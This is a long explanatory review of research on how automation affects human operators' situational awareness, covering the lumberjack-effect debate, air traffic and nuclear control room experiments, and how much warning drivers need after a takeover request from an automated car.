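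Willems and Heiney tested 16 working air traffic controllers with paper strips, with electronic strips that flagged conflicts, and with a full planning tool, in light and heavy traffic. Each took turns as the radar controller, who directs the aircraft, and as the data controller, who assists. They were less aware of the traffic as data controllers, as passive processing predicts, but data controllers also have different duties, and only their gaze had shifted to the tool, so either difference could also explain the result. Awareness generally fell with more automation, although the ordering varied between measures, and on some the controllers did worst with the intermediate version. The controllers were also new to the tool, so some of the loss may have come from the effort of learning it.

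### An expert system that stops working

The usual evidence for passive processing is an experiment that Endsley and Esin Kiris published in 1995. Participants solved navigation problems with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a choice. A problem from Endsley and Kiris's 1993 experiment illustrates the task. The participant is leaving town late with four gallons of petrol and has to choose between a freeway, a two-lane highway and a main road. The freeway is fastest but needs 4.2 gallons. The highway needs 3.2 gallons and takes twenty minutes longer. The main road needs slightly less petrol than the highway but takes over half an hour longer than it. The program recommends the highway, with a probability of 63%.

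In the 1995 experiment, participants had different amounts of control. Some made every decision unaided, and others received recommendations from an expert system. At higher levels of automation, the system acted if the participant agreed, acted unless the participant objected, or acted alone. The system then failed, and all participants had to make decisions unaided.

People who had worked with more automation had lower awareness and took longer to decide after the failure. They perceived the basic facts about as well as people who had worked by hand, but understood less of what those facts meant. If they had become bored or stopped looking, they should have missed the facts too, so Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. Willems and Heiney draw the practical lesson that lower levels of automation kept people involved in decisions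 and better able to carry on by hand.

The inference is reasonable, but it rules out some explanations only for this task, in which problems stayed on a screen until they were answered. Motorway traffic keeps moving whether or not the driver responds, and vigilance has far more chance to fade during an hour of watching it. Low awareness and slow decisions also occurred under the same conditions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the delay low awareness caused. Some of the delay could have come from the surprise of losing the expert system.

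### An experiment that does not fit

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested a much finer set of steps in automation and found that awareness did not fall each time the computer took over another decision. It should have if passive processing alone explained the decline. They divided control tasks into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They then gave each function to the person, the computer or both, which produced ten levels.

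| Level | Generates options | Selects one | Implements it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
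| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Levels 9 and 10 differ only in monitoring, which the person shares at Level 9 and leaves to the computer at Level 10.

In a task like a simple video game, coloured boxes of different sizes moved at different speeds towards the centre of a screen, and participants had to eliminate them before they arrived. There were always too many, so participants needed a strategy for deciding which to let go. Thirty students each did four ten-minute trials. In two of the trials, the automation failed three times without warning and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked SAGAT questions.

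Kaber and Endsley report that students dealt with the most boxes at Levels 2 and 3, where they made all the decisions and the computer helped carry them out. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer generated options together. The fewest boxes were missed at Levels 7 and 8, and the most under manual control.

Students were slowest to recover after a failure if they had been working at Level 3 or Level 8. Both levels involved lining up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley suggest that the students were concentrating on future boxes and so lost track of what was happening, including that the computer had stopped.

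Perception and projection didn't differ significantly between levels of automation, but comprehension did. It was best at Levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer did some or all of the selecting. Surprisingly, students at these levels understood the priorities of the task better than students working entirely by hand. The proposed explanation is that choosing boxes by hand left less time to look at them.

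Manual control does not guarantee good awareness, because a person can be too busy to understand what is going on. The level 8 results are even harder to explain with a simple theory, since students there had good comprehension but recovered badly. They may have known which boxes mattered without knowing what the computer was doing.

The experiment also had little chance of detecting several of the other causes. Ten minutes is short for vigilance to fade, and three failures in a trial would stop most people from relying too much on the automation. The students had no other task to turn to. Data was also limited, since each level had only six trials with failures and six with awareness questions if the researchers spread the trials evenly. Because the failures and the questions came in separate trials, the researchers couldn't check directly whether a student who understood more just before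 a failure recovered faster from it.

### Degrees of automation

Several later researchers sorted automation slightly differently, by the stage of a person's thinking that it replaces. In a car, automation at the first stage might detect traffic cones. At the second stage it infers from them that a lane is closed, at the third it decides to move left, and at the fourth it turns the wheel. Each stage can be automated to a higher or lower level, so at the third stage a car might either suggest moving left or make the decision itself.

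Automation has a higher degree if it reaches a later stage, has a higher level within a stage, or both. By this definition, we can rank a car that steers above one that only warns, but we can't say how much higher its degree of automation is. Some pairs can't be ranked at all, such as a car that fully automates the analysis of the road and one that analyses less of it but sometimes suggests a manoeuvre.

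A 2014 meta-analysis used this scale to combine 18 experiments. It tested a prediction its authors called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) describes the prediction that a higher degree of automation should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but harm performance more when it fails, because the person has lost awareness.

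The meta-analysis measured these relationships with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. For each experiment, the researchers took every pair of conditions and asked whether the one with more automation also had the higher score. If it always did, tau is +1, and if it always had the lower score, tau is −1. Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and people perform best with the highest but equally well with the other two. Two pairs agree and one is a tie, so with the usual correction for ties:

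τ = 2 / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82

The averages across experiments were:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Rose with more automation | No clear change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Performance after return to manual control | 9 | −0.34 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

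A rank correlation shows whether two things tend to move in the same or opposite directions, but not how far they move. Tau is −1 whether a driver's awareness falls from 90% to 89% to 88% as automation increases or from 90% to 50% to 10%. Tau can also be near zero when a strong relationship changes direction, for example if awareness is best at a medium degree of automation. The numbers in the table are averages of taus, so −0.29 doesn't mean a 29% loss of awareness.

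The researchers counted any difference that wasn't statistically significant as a tie. Small experiments produce many such ties, so the averages may understate the real trends. But the evidence for the awareness trend is weak. The meta-analysis used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, and the awareness trend was barely significant, with a p-value of 0.049. A two-sided test would have given about 0.10. The awareness measure also combined SAGAT scores and questionnaires with errors such as following bad advice from the automation, which brings back the circularity problem because it counts an error as lost awareness.

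The evidence is much stronger for routine performance and for the general idea of a trade-off, although two of the eleven awareness results were in the opposite direction, including the one from the experiment with the coloured boxes.

### A boundary between analysing and choosing

The most practical proposal in the meta-analysis is that problems begin when automation moves from analysing information to selecting actions. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) describes the earlier assumption that a medium degree of automation is the best compromise, since it keeps the person at least partly in the loop. A boundary between analysis and action selection would give designers a more definite guide. For example, they could have the car alert the driver that the lane is closed and a van is approaching, but leave the driver to choose what to do.

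Six of the 18 experiments compared automation on both sides of the boundary. In these, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a return to manual control. The second average comes from only two of the six experiments. In one, the 2012 experiment on decision aids, awareness also fell, with a tau of −0.71. In the other, performance after the failure got worse but awareness did not change.

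Two experiments are a small basis for a design rule. They also leave in doubt the proposed explanation that people who choose their own actions keep the awareness they need to take over, because one of them found poor takeover without a loss of awareness. People might instead have been out of practice, or slow to accept that the automation had failed. The boundary may still be real, since choosing for oneself is a plausible way to stay engaged, but these experiments can't establish where it lies.

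### The nuclear control room

Most of the people in those 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts in realistic simulations. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning argued that the results might not apply to professionals doing complex work, and in 2019 they published data from a simulated nuclear control room. Trained operators tested the plant's pressure relief system with a computerised procedure system that had a manual version and three degrees of automation. During the tests, a valve failed to close.

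More automation did not make the operators significantly worse at dealing with the valve, and their awareness scores went up. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The most important is that the valve that failed was part of the plant, and the automation that helped the operators kept working throughout. Working automation should make a fault easier to manage, so a good result with more automation does not contradict the model. Researchers were still arguing about what should count as an automation failure in 2024, in an exchange around the article *Understanding Automation Failure*.

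The objection is sound as a defence of the model, but operators of real plants also have to deal with valves. Bainbridge worried that automation would leave people unable to handle a fault in the process, and in this experiment it apparently did not. The experiment is therefore some evidence against that concern, even if it isn't a proper test of the lumberjack effect.

Wickens and colleagues also object to the awareness measure, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. This is a serious gap in the measure, and a SAGAT question asking whether the valve was open would have filled it.

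Wickens and colleagues' remaining points are more mixed. There were eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to detect a real difference, but many of the experiments in the meta-analysis had the same weakness. The researchers didn't measure routine performance, so they couldn't have found a trade-off between routine and failure performance, though they could still have found that more automation made failure performance worse. The operators also reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight. They may be right, but feeling out of the loop is weak evidence when performance has held up.

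Neither side has shown what happens when highly automated support fails while experienced operators are using it. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open.

### When the simpler aid fails

An air traffic control experiment published in 2025 weakens the case that awareness declines steadily with each degree of automation. In a simulation, 192 participants had to keep aircraft from coming too close together. A lower-degree aid highlighted conflicts and near misses but left the person to resolve the conflicts, while a higher-degree aid resolved conflicts by itself. Some participants had one aid and some had both, and the automation failed once.

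| Aids the participant had | What failed | Missed failures compared with the top row |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-degree only | Higher-degree aid | – |
| Both | Higher-degree aid only | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Both | Both aids | 15 percentage points more |
| Lower-degree only | Lower-degree aid | 42 percentage points more |

When the higher-degree aid failed but the highlighting still worked, participants with both aids noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than participants with only the higher-degree aid. This makes sense because an unresolved conflict is easy to spot when it is highlighted. When the highlighting failed too, participants with both aids missed more failures than those who had never had highlighting.

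The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the lumberjack effect. Participants missed far more failures with the aid that only highlighted conflicts than with the aid that resolved them, the opposite of what the model predicts. The researchers think participants relied on the highlighting to know where to look. When it failed, nothing on the screen drew their attention to the conflict, and they had stopped searching on their own. This form of over-reliance works through attention and can occur well below the boundary between analysing information and choosing actions.

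A car that outlines pedestrians and cones on its windscreen might have the same effect. The driver could be steering and making every decision, yet overlook a set of cones that the car had not outlined. The increase in misses may not be 42 percentage points on a real road, since drivers have more to look at and more to lose than people watching a radar display. But keeping people involved in decisions won't protect their awareness if they let the system decide what they look at.

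### What drivers do with the freed attention

In driving, whether automation raises or lowers awareness depends heavily on what drivers do with the attention it frees. Joost de Winter and colleagues reviewed the research in 2014 and found that, compared with manual driving, awareness improved when drivers used that attention to look for things on the road and deteriorated when they turned to other tasks.

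Automation can improve awareness when people use the capacity it frees for the task. Steering and keeping a safe distance take effort, so a driver relieved of both can look further ahead and check her mirrors more often. The students with the coloured boxes seem to have benefited in a similar way when the computer took over some of the choosing.

This also means an average across drivers can be misleading. If half the drivers in an experiment watch the road and half watch a film, their average awareness may be about the same as in manual driving, and the researchers might report that automation makes no difference. If researchers tell every driver to look out for hazards, they measure how aware drivers can be during automated driving, which could be very different from how aware they are without that instruction.

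Drivers in the studies where awareness improved had a reason to look. The driver with the book has none until the chime sounds.

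## How a driver rebuilds awareness after a takeover request

When a chime signals a takeover request, a driver who has been reading has to notice it, put her book down, take the wheel, look at the road, scan ahead and in the mirrors, work out why the car is handing over, choose an action and steady the car. These steps overlap. For example, she can have both hands on the wheel while she is still reading, and she can brake before she has identified the hazard.

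### From the chime to the wheel

*Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*, a report from the German vehicle inspection company DEKRA, describes an experiment in which four drivers made no attempt to take control after the takeover chime. Takeovers went significantly better when the instruction was communicated clearly, and drivers took an average of 5.1 seconds to put their hands on the wheel. DEKRA's psychologists see this delay as a sign that the drivers were developing awareness. That may be right, but drivers could also take five seconds because they were looking for somewhere to put a phone.

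How quickly a driver can set aside another task after a takeover request depends partly on what she is holding. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) cites an experiment in which people watching a film on a dashboard tablet moved their attention to the road in under two seconds, since they had nothing to put down. In another experiment, many drivers glanced at the road after the request and then returned to what they had been doing.

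Drivers get their hands back on the wheel quickly, and Zeeb and colleagues found in 2016 that doing another task made no significant difference to how soon they did so. However, people who had been reading or watching videos then strayed further from the centre of the lane. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, conclude from results like these that the hard part of a takeover is perceiving and thinking rather than moving. They also cite a training experiment in which people who had practised takeovers regained control faster than people who had only studied written materials or a tutorial, although the practice did not improve where they looked.

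People can take in the gist of a scene within a second. A driver looking up from a book might see a motorway with something blocking the lane ahead. Other information comes later. In a 2018 experiment by Vogelpohl and colleagues, drivers who had been reading or playing games were slower to look at the side mirrors and speedometer after taking over than undistracted drivers.

If a driver can't see a reason for the request on the road, she may look for one inside the car. Participants in the Department for Transport study did this even though the display showed only an instruction to take control. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues had eight professional driving assessors think aloud in real traffic jams, in a car that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden human operator. The assessors wanted the system to be transparent and predictable, and they regarded continuous awareness as necessary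 for trusting it or acting. That is a problem for conditional automation, whose main attraction is that the driver can stop paying attention.

Control can remain unsteady after the driver takes over. The US Department of Transportation (2026) describes an experiment in which people slowed down and their steering varied more at Level 3, while speed and steering were stable at Levels 0 and 5. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed around 40 seconds to regain full, stable control.

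Drivers may also not realise how incomplete their awareness is. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports an experiment at Macquarie University in which people using driving automation overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond. They also recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually.

### Timing the picture

Researchers have recorded takeover times as short as one second. Lu, citing a 2016 study by Samuel and colleagues, argues that drivers probably need much longer to rebuild awareness. To find out how much longer, researchers have to time how long drivers take to understand the situation rather than how long they take to grasp the wheel.

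In a 2017 study by Lu, Coster and de Winter, 34 people watched clips of traffic on a three-lane road but did no driving. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each one, participants rebuilt the scene on a screen by placing cars where they remembered them and indicating how fast each was going relative to their own car. The researchers compared the number, positions and speeds of these cars with those in the clip.

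People estimated the number of cars better after watching longer clips, but the improvement levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. The Department for Transport summarises the results as 7 to 20 seconds to reproduce the layout and 20 seconds or more to judge relative speeds. The longest clip was 20 seconds, so the experiment can't show how much more time people would have needed. In the closed-lane example, the van's speed matters most because it determines whether the driver can safely pull out in front.

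Participants also looked at the mirrors less often the longer they watched. Lu suggests that they first estimated the overall traffic pattern and then turned to individual cars.

These times could overestimate or underestimate how long a driver needs in a real takeover. A driver avoiding cones needs to know about the van but not about every car on the road, so she might be ready sooner. But she might also need longer, because the participants were already looking at the screen when the clip began, had no book to put down or car to control, and knew what the test would be.

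*Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) added a decision to the task. Thirty-two people watched clips of 1 to 20 seconds, some of which showed a car ahead slowing to a stop in their lane. They chose whether to swerve left, swerve right, only brake or not take over, then rebuilt the scene. After watching a hazardous scene for nine seconds, they chose correctly 75% of the time. The driver approaching the cones at 120 km/h also has nine seconds, but putting down her book takes up some of that time.

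The hazard generally made no difference to how well people reconstructed the traffic scene, except in the one-second clip, where it kept them from looking in the rear-view mirror. A driver who looks up and immediately sees the cones might likewise not check the mirror and miss the van.

A Dutch simulator experiment tested awareness in people who had to take back control. Fifty drivers played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself during a trip of about 45 minutes. Takeover requests came as the car approached eight latent hazards, which are situations with visible signs that a danger might develop, such as a parked van that could hide a pedestrian. Drivers given four seconds before they had to resume driving looked at 29% of the hazards on average, and those given six seconds looked at 47%.

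With two extra seconds, drivers therefore noticed about one and a half more of the eight hazards, but they still missed more than half. No group drove by hand throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these misses were due to automation. Still, the result is consistent with the finding from the video experiments that awareness continues to improve well after a driver could have grabbed the wheel.

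### The UK user-in-charge study

In the UK, a "user-in-charge" is someone in the driving seat who isn't legally the driver while the car drives itself but must take over on request. Researchers recruited 97 people for the Department for Transport's study of what users-in-charge do when asked to take over, 66 at University College London and 31 at Loughborough University. They excluded people who had simulator sickness, didn't follow the instructions or had missing data, and analysed data from the remaining 87.

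Each person went through eight automated drives of about two to four minutes. In six of them, they watched a film on a phone in a cradle, played Tetris on a handheld phone, read a magazine, did a word search or sudoku, sipped water, or moved cotton balls from a bag to a cup on their chest to mimic eating popcorn. In the other two, they had nothing to do. Some drives ended at roadworks, where drivers had to slow from 68 mph, and others ended as a 37 mph traffic jam cleared and drivers had to speed up. The researchers told people to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe, but did not say what to do with the phone or magazine.

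| Activity | Fully stopped and put away, Loughborough | Fully stopped and put away, UCL | Mean takeover time, Loughborough | Mean takeover time, UCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film on phone in cradle | 43.5% | 15.5% | 4.57 s | 4.28 s |
| Tetris on handheld phone | 82.6% | 12.1% | 5.25 s | 4.58 s |
| Magazine | 95.7% | 90.3% | 4.50 s | 4.33 s |
| Word search or sudoku | 83.3% | 79.7% | 4.67 s | 4.43 s |
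| "Popcorn" | 79.2% | 81.4% | 4.59 s | 4.02 s |
| Water | 87.5% | 88.1% | 3.87 s | 3.11 s |
| Nothing, roadworks | – | – | 3.58 s | 3.12 s |
| Nothing, congestion | – | – | 3.24 s | 3.08 s |

At UCL, nearly nine in ten people playing Tetris started driving without fully stopping the game. Many couldn't switch it off properly, so the music kept playing from the passenger seat and they repeatedly glanced back at it. At Loughborough, most people put the phone away. UCL drivers got control as soon as they pressed a pedal or turned the wheel by more than 5 degrees, while Loughborough drivers had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher gave them control. Having to say this may have prompted them to put the phone away first. But the two simulators also differed in other ways, and only 24 of the people analysed were at Loughborough.

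Individual takeover times ranged from 0.7 to 24.4 seconds. The slowest driver had been reading a magazine, and several people took longer than the 10 seconds that the rules for lane-keeping systems allow. Some may have been slow because they were careful. At UCL, for example, some people were delayed because they stopped to put the lid back on a pen. Some of the people who took over quickly were still using their phones.

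Few drivers made much use of their mirrors. Between the takeover request and the end of 30 seconds of manual driving, drivers looked on average at the road for more than 21 seconds, at the right-hand mirror for about a third of a second, and at the rear-view mirror for a quarter of a second. They looked longer at the activity they were supposed to have stopped than at either mirror, averaging 0.91 seconds at Loughborough and 0.53 at UCL. Five people never looked in a mirror in any of their drives. Drivers might have checked their mirrors more if they had needed to change lanes, but both scenarios required only a change of speed, though drivers ought to know what is behind them before they brake, too.

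The researchers also timed how long drivers took to adapt their speed, as a sign that they understood the situation. At the roadworks, UCL drivers took 14 to 19 seconds on average to slow to 60 mph once a 50 mph sign was in view, compared with 3 to 5 seconds at Loughborough. UCL drivers who had been doing nothing took 18.9 seconds, longer than after any activity except Tetris, which makes it hard to accept the Department for Transport's view that the activities caused part of the delay at UCL. The difference between the two sites probably has more to do with the simulators or the procedure than with awareness.

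The activities had no significant effect on swerving or on people's ratings of their own awareness. But one participant said, "After the phone and Tetris activity, you kind of forget where you are."

The study has no baseline of ordinary manual driving, so poor control might reflect poor driving skills or an unfamiliar simulator rather than lost awareness. With eight requests in short drives, participants could learn to expect the next one, and they might have remembered the road signs from earlier drives. The researchers also didn't stress that users-in-charge need not watch the road, which may be why some readers kept glancing up from their magazines. The study excluded people who wear glasses, although a driver who has to change from reading glasses to driving glasses has an extra step. It could therefore easily underestimate how long a driver would need to take over after an hour of undisturbed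 reading.

### Whether another activity does harm

Non-driving activities added up to about two seconds to the average takeover in the UK study, but results from other experiments conflict on whether they do harm. Marti and colleagues found in 2022 that drivers who were absorbed in reading aloud right up to an unplanned request had more collisions than undistracted drivers. In *Driver Takeover Performance under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, people who had to summarise the news took longest to take over, were slower to look back at the road, and had worse awareness.

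However, an activity can keep a driver awake. Miller and colleagues reported in 2015 that 6% of people watching videos or reading on a tablet showed drowsiness, compared with 27% of people supervising the automation. In a 2024 experiment by Jiang, Wang and Tang, people playing games took over faster than people monitoring the road. The researchers inferred awareness from takeover time, acceleration and time to collision, so the result is better evidence of the players' alertness than of their knowledge of what was around them.

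The disagreement probably comes partly from how alert drivers are when they aren't reading. Hardly anyone gets drowsy during a four-minute drive, so reading a magazine can only slow drivers down. But after an hour of watching an empty motorway, a driver who isn't reading may fall asleep.

The type of activity also matters. Gold and colleagues found in 2015 that drivers handled unplanned takeovers better after mental tasks than after tasks that used their eyes and hands. People in the UK study who chose a recorded talk as their film tended to listen to it while looking around. Listening might therefore keep a driver alert while reducing her awareness less than reading would, though a demanding talk could still absorb her attention.

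### Why some drivers manage better

Some people handle the same takeover much better than others. Schnebelen and colleagues tested 113 drivers aged 20 to 60 in a deliberately difficult scenario. They read text on a side screen while their car followed another at 110 km/h. The lead car then changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead, which triggered the takeover request. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane.

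The text disappeared two seconds before the takeover request, and the first of two fast cars entered the driver's blind spot three seconds after the request. The driver therefore had five seconds to see that car and judge its speed. The driver could then pull out between the two cars, wait for both to pass, or brake to a stop.

The researchers used driving experience and a set of psychological tests to predict who would avoid a collision. Their best model was right 70.79% of the time. The most important factor was spatial working memory, measured by how well drivers remembered a sequence of positions. This makes sense, since a driver who has seen the fast car in the mirror has to remember it once it is in her blind spot. Hand-eye coordination and annual mileage were also useful predictors. The model's accuracy is only modestly impressive, because 59% of drivers crashed in the earlier experiment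 that supplied the scenario, and predicting a crash every time would have been right that often.

Surprisingly, people who were better at suppressing distractions and stopping unwanted responses were more likely to crash. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that these people may have concentrated so hard on the reading that they struggled to switch away from it. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known.

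In previous studies, experienced drivers took over more skilfully than novices but no faster, so a car that estimated a driver's readiness from reaction time alone would miss the advantage of experience. Age explained only a small part of the differences in performance.

Head injuries may also affect takeovers. Binghamton University's *History of head injury could affect your ability to use self-driving vehicles* (2026) describes a simulator experiment that compared ice hockey players who had a history of concussions or repeated head impacts with people of about the same age who didn't play high-contact sports. The players succeeded in 81% of takeovers and the others in 93%. The players also kept control for less time and did worse on questions about what would happen in the next few seconds. They did no worse on general cognitive tests and reported no more mental stress.

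This pattern suggests a problem with projection that ordinary tests might miss. But according to the Austrian newspaper Krone, each group had only 17 people, and the players merely tended to be slower to take over. If every driver had the same number of takeovers, two players failing all of theirs would account for the 12-point gap. Hockey players may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to head injuries, so the experiment can't show that the injuries caused the difference.

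### What a better request can do

Designers can make a request easier to notice, more informative or earlier. These changes can affect speed and awareness differently.

A driver reading a book can still hear an alert, and a driver wearing headphones can feel her seat vibrate. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (Berger, Damm and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that requests combining sound and visuals work better than requests using either alone. Lu cites a review of 129 experiments that found the type of signal influenced how quickly drivers took over. Neither finding shows that the driver understands more. A vibration can get her attention, but it gives her no information about the van unless she has learned what it means. Speech can give her that information, though she needs time to hear it.

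In previous work cited by Berger and colleagues, takeover requests that told drivers which action to take made them respond faster, while those that told them more about the hazard improved their awareness, judging by their eye movements. A request to "move left" might therefore produce a quick response from a driver who hasn't checked whether the left lane is clear. A message such as "lane closed ahead" gives her a reason to look but leaves her to decide what to do.

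Berger and colleagues tested in a laboratory whether people respond faster when they know what kind of task is coming. Forty-five people watched videos of a car driving and pressed a key to respond to each task. Beforehand, a cue told them either whether they would have to change lane or speed, or only that a task was coming. They were about 40 milliseconds faster with the informative cue, in which time a car at 120 km/h travels 1.3 metres. They didn't make fewer errors, but they made errors in only about 1% of trials, so there was little room for improvement.

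In half the trials, a word task interrupted participants after the cue, as a phone call might interrupt a driver during a takeover. The interruption reduced the benefit of the informative cue from 50 to 37 milliseconds. The experiment did not measure awareness, and pressing a key after a clear instruction is much simpler than finding a gap in traffic. Explaining a request may still be worthwhile even if it saves only 40 milliseconds, because the main benefit might be a better decision.

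Giving a takeover request in stages seems to help drivers respond faster and with more awareness. In *When there is no rush to take over* (2026), 32 people in a simulator approached motorway exits where they would have to take over. Some requests came in a single stage, and others progressed from information to a warning to a command, using speech, moving visuals or both. With the staged requests, people looked at the road sooner and took over faster. They were also better prepared in what they had perceived and understood before taking over, and they reported more trust and less mental workload. Performance improved especially for people who waited for the command before responding. They may have learned something from the earlier messages without acting on them.

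Lu tested a different first stage, a request to watch the road without taking over. Forty-one drivers approached zebra crossings in a simulator. The monitoring request came 12 seconds before the crossing, and if pedestrians stepped out, a takeover request followed five seconds before the car would have hit them. With both requests, drivers looked at the road earlier and took over better than with a takeover request alone. They also had a lower workload and more trust.

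The drivers who got two requests had about seven seconds more notice, so the experiment doesn't show that two requests are better than one early takeover request. But a monitoring request has the advantage that the driver can go back to her book if nobody crosses. After enough uneventful crossings, though, she may stop looking up.

Highlighting the hazards themselves could help drivers perceive them. It need not delay takeovers, since *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) reports no delay when drivers were shown what the car had perceived. But a car may request a takeover because it can't interpret what is ahead, so relying on its highlighting, as people did in the air traffic experiment, would be especially risky at a handover.

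## How much time a driver should be given

Drivers can have their hands on the wheel within a few seconds of a takeover request, but people who watched clips of traffic needed 7 to 20 seconds to learn where the cars around them were. The time budget can be short if drivers only need to take the wheel. Giving them time to become aware of the traffic may require more warning than the car can provide, because it can't warn them of a problem before detecting it.

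### What the average leaves out

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. The lowest was 0.69 seconds and the highest was 19.79 seconds, from an experiment in which the takeover request was a 60-second countdown and drivers had no reason to hurry.

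The figure of 2.72 seconds is probably too low for ordinary drivers. The averages leave out cases where people didn't react at all. Many experiments also had each person take over several times, and people were about a second faster the second time. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds, so the driver with the book would probably need longer. Only five of the experiments used real cars.

A more serious problem is that takeover times have a right-skewed distribution. Most drivers respond within two or three seconds and hardly anyone can be much faster than that, but a few take far longer. The figures that Zhang and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of how much longer. In 14 experiments that gave both numbers, the mean was 1.123 times the median. Suppose that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a common right-skewed curve in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve.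 Then:

mean ÷ median = exp(σ² ÷ 2)

Here σ is the spread of the logarithms, and a ratio of 1.123 makes it about 0.48. If the mean is 2.72 seconds, the median is about 2.42, and the time that 95% of drivers would beat is:

2.42 × exp(1.645 × 0.48) ≈ 5.3 seconds

One driver in 20 would take longer than this, and one in 100 would take longer than 7.4 seconds. About four in ten would take longer than the mean, so a time budget equal to the mean would run out before they had touched the controls.

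The true tail is probably longer than this calculation suggests, because a driver who has fallen asleep doesn't belong on the same curve as one looking for somewhere to put a phone. Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages can't show which time budget is safe, because crashes depend on the extreme cases.

### Drivers take longer when they have longer

In an experiment comparing a short time budget with a long one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average to resume control with the long one. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites a review that found a larger difference. Drivers under no time pressure took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers who had to hurry, depending on what they had been doing.

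Zhang and colleagues distinguish how fast drivers can intervene from how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare may check her mirrors and adjust her seat before she touches the wheel. Her takeover time is longer, but she may be better prepared, so designers shouldn't necessarily aim for a low average.

This makes it risky to set one time budget using takeover times measured under another. An experiment with a four-second budget will produce quick takeovers, which could make four seconds seem enough. A designer who adds two seconds also can't assume that drivers will have two more seconds for the manoeuvre.

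### Five seconds, seven seconds and fifty

Seven seconds is a common time budget in takeover experiments. *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared budgets of seven and five seconds in a BMW simulator. Thirty-two BMW employees did a visual search task while the car drove itself at 120 km/h. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal an accident in their lane, and a takeover request sounded either five or seven seconds before they would have hit it. Another 17 employees drove the same route by hand and got no warning sound. The researchers analysed data from 28 of the employees in the self-driving car and 13 of those who drove by hand.

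Drivers given seven seconds responded later than those given five. They first braked after 3.10 seconds on average and first steered after 3.65, compared with 2.06 and 2.27 seconds for the five-second group. Liang and colleagues put the average takeover time, counting whichever input came first, at 2.89 seconds for drivers given seven seconds and 2.10 for those given five. Drivers therefore used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds before they acted and had about 1.2 more for the manoeuvre.

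The drivers who took over from automation still handled the car much more roughly than people who had been driving all along. Their peak acceleration, including braking and sideways acceleration, averaged 6.8 m/s² with five seconds and 5.7 m/s² with seven, a difference that was not statistically significant. The manual drivers averaged 2.9 and 1.8 m/s². In the five-second group, three people stopped needlessly or swerved onto the hard shoulder. With either time budget, only a minority of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder, which had no consequences because the next lane was always empty.

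Drivers using automation who were given seven seconds had more time left when they started to act than manual drivers given five, yet their peak acceleration was about twice as high. Gold and colleagues conclude that two extra seconds can't fully make up for having been out of the loop. The manual drivers were also already holding the wheel and feeling how the car responded, so awareness may not explain the whole difference. The groups were also small, with only five manual drivers in the five-second condition. Even so, the experiment gives little support for treating seven seconds as sufficient.

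In a Nottingham experiment reported in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues tested a much longer time budget. They compared 5 and 50 seconds' notice with 16 drivers, the longer period representing a handover before an expected motorway exit. The simulated car followed a traffic jam at 40 mph, and the jam cleared just before the automation switched off. Each driver experienced both periods twice, once after playing Tetris on a tablet and once without the game. In most experiments drivers can take over as soon as they like, but here they had to wait until the period ended, so the researchers could isolate the effect of the time.

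Drivers sped up to suit the empty road sooner after 50 seconds' notice than after 5. They averaged 63.9 mph over the first minute of manual driving, compared with 60.7 mph after the shorter notice, but the difference had almost gone by the end of that minute. Pampel and colleagues take the quicker adjustment as a sign of better situational awareness. However, they didn't ask the drivers what they knew, and three measures of how drivers scanned the road showed no significant difference. Drivers might also have sped up sooner because they were impatient after waiting 50 seconds to take over.

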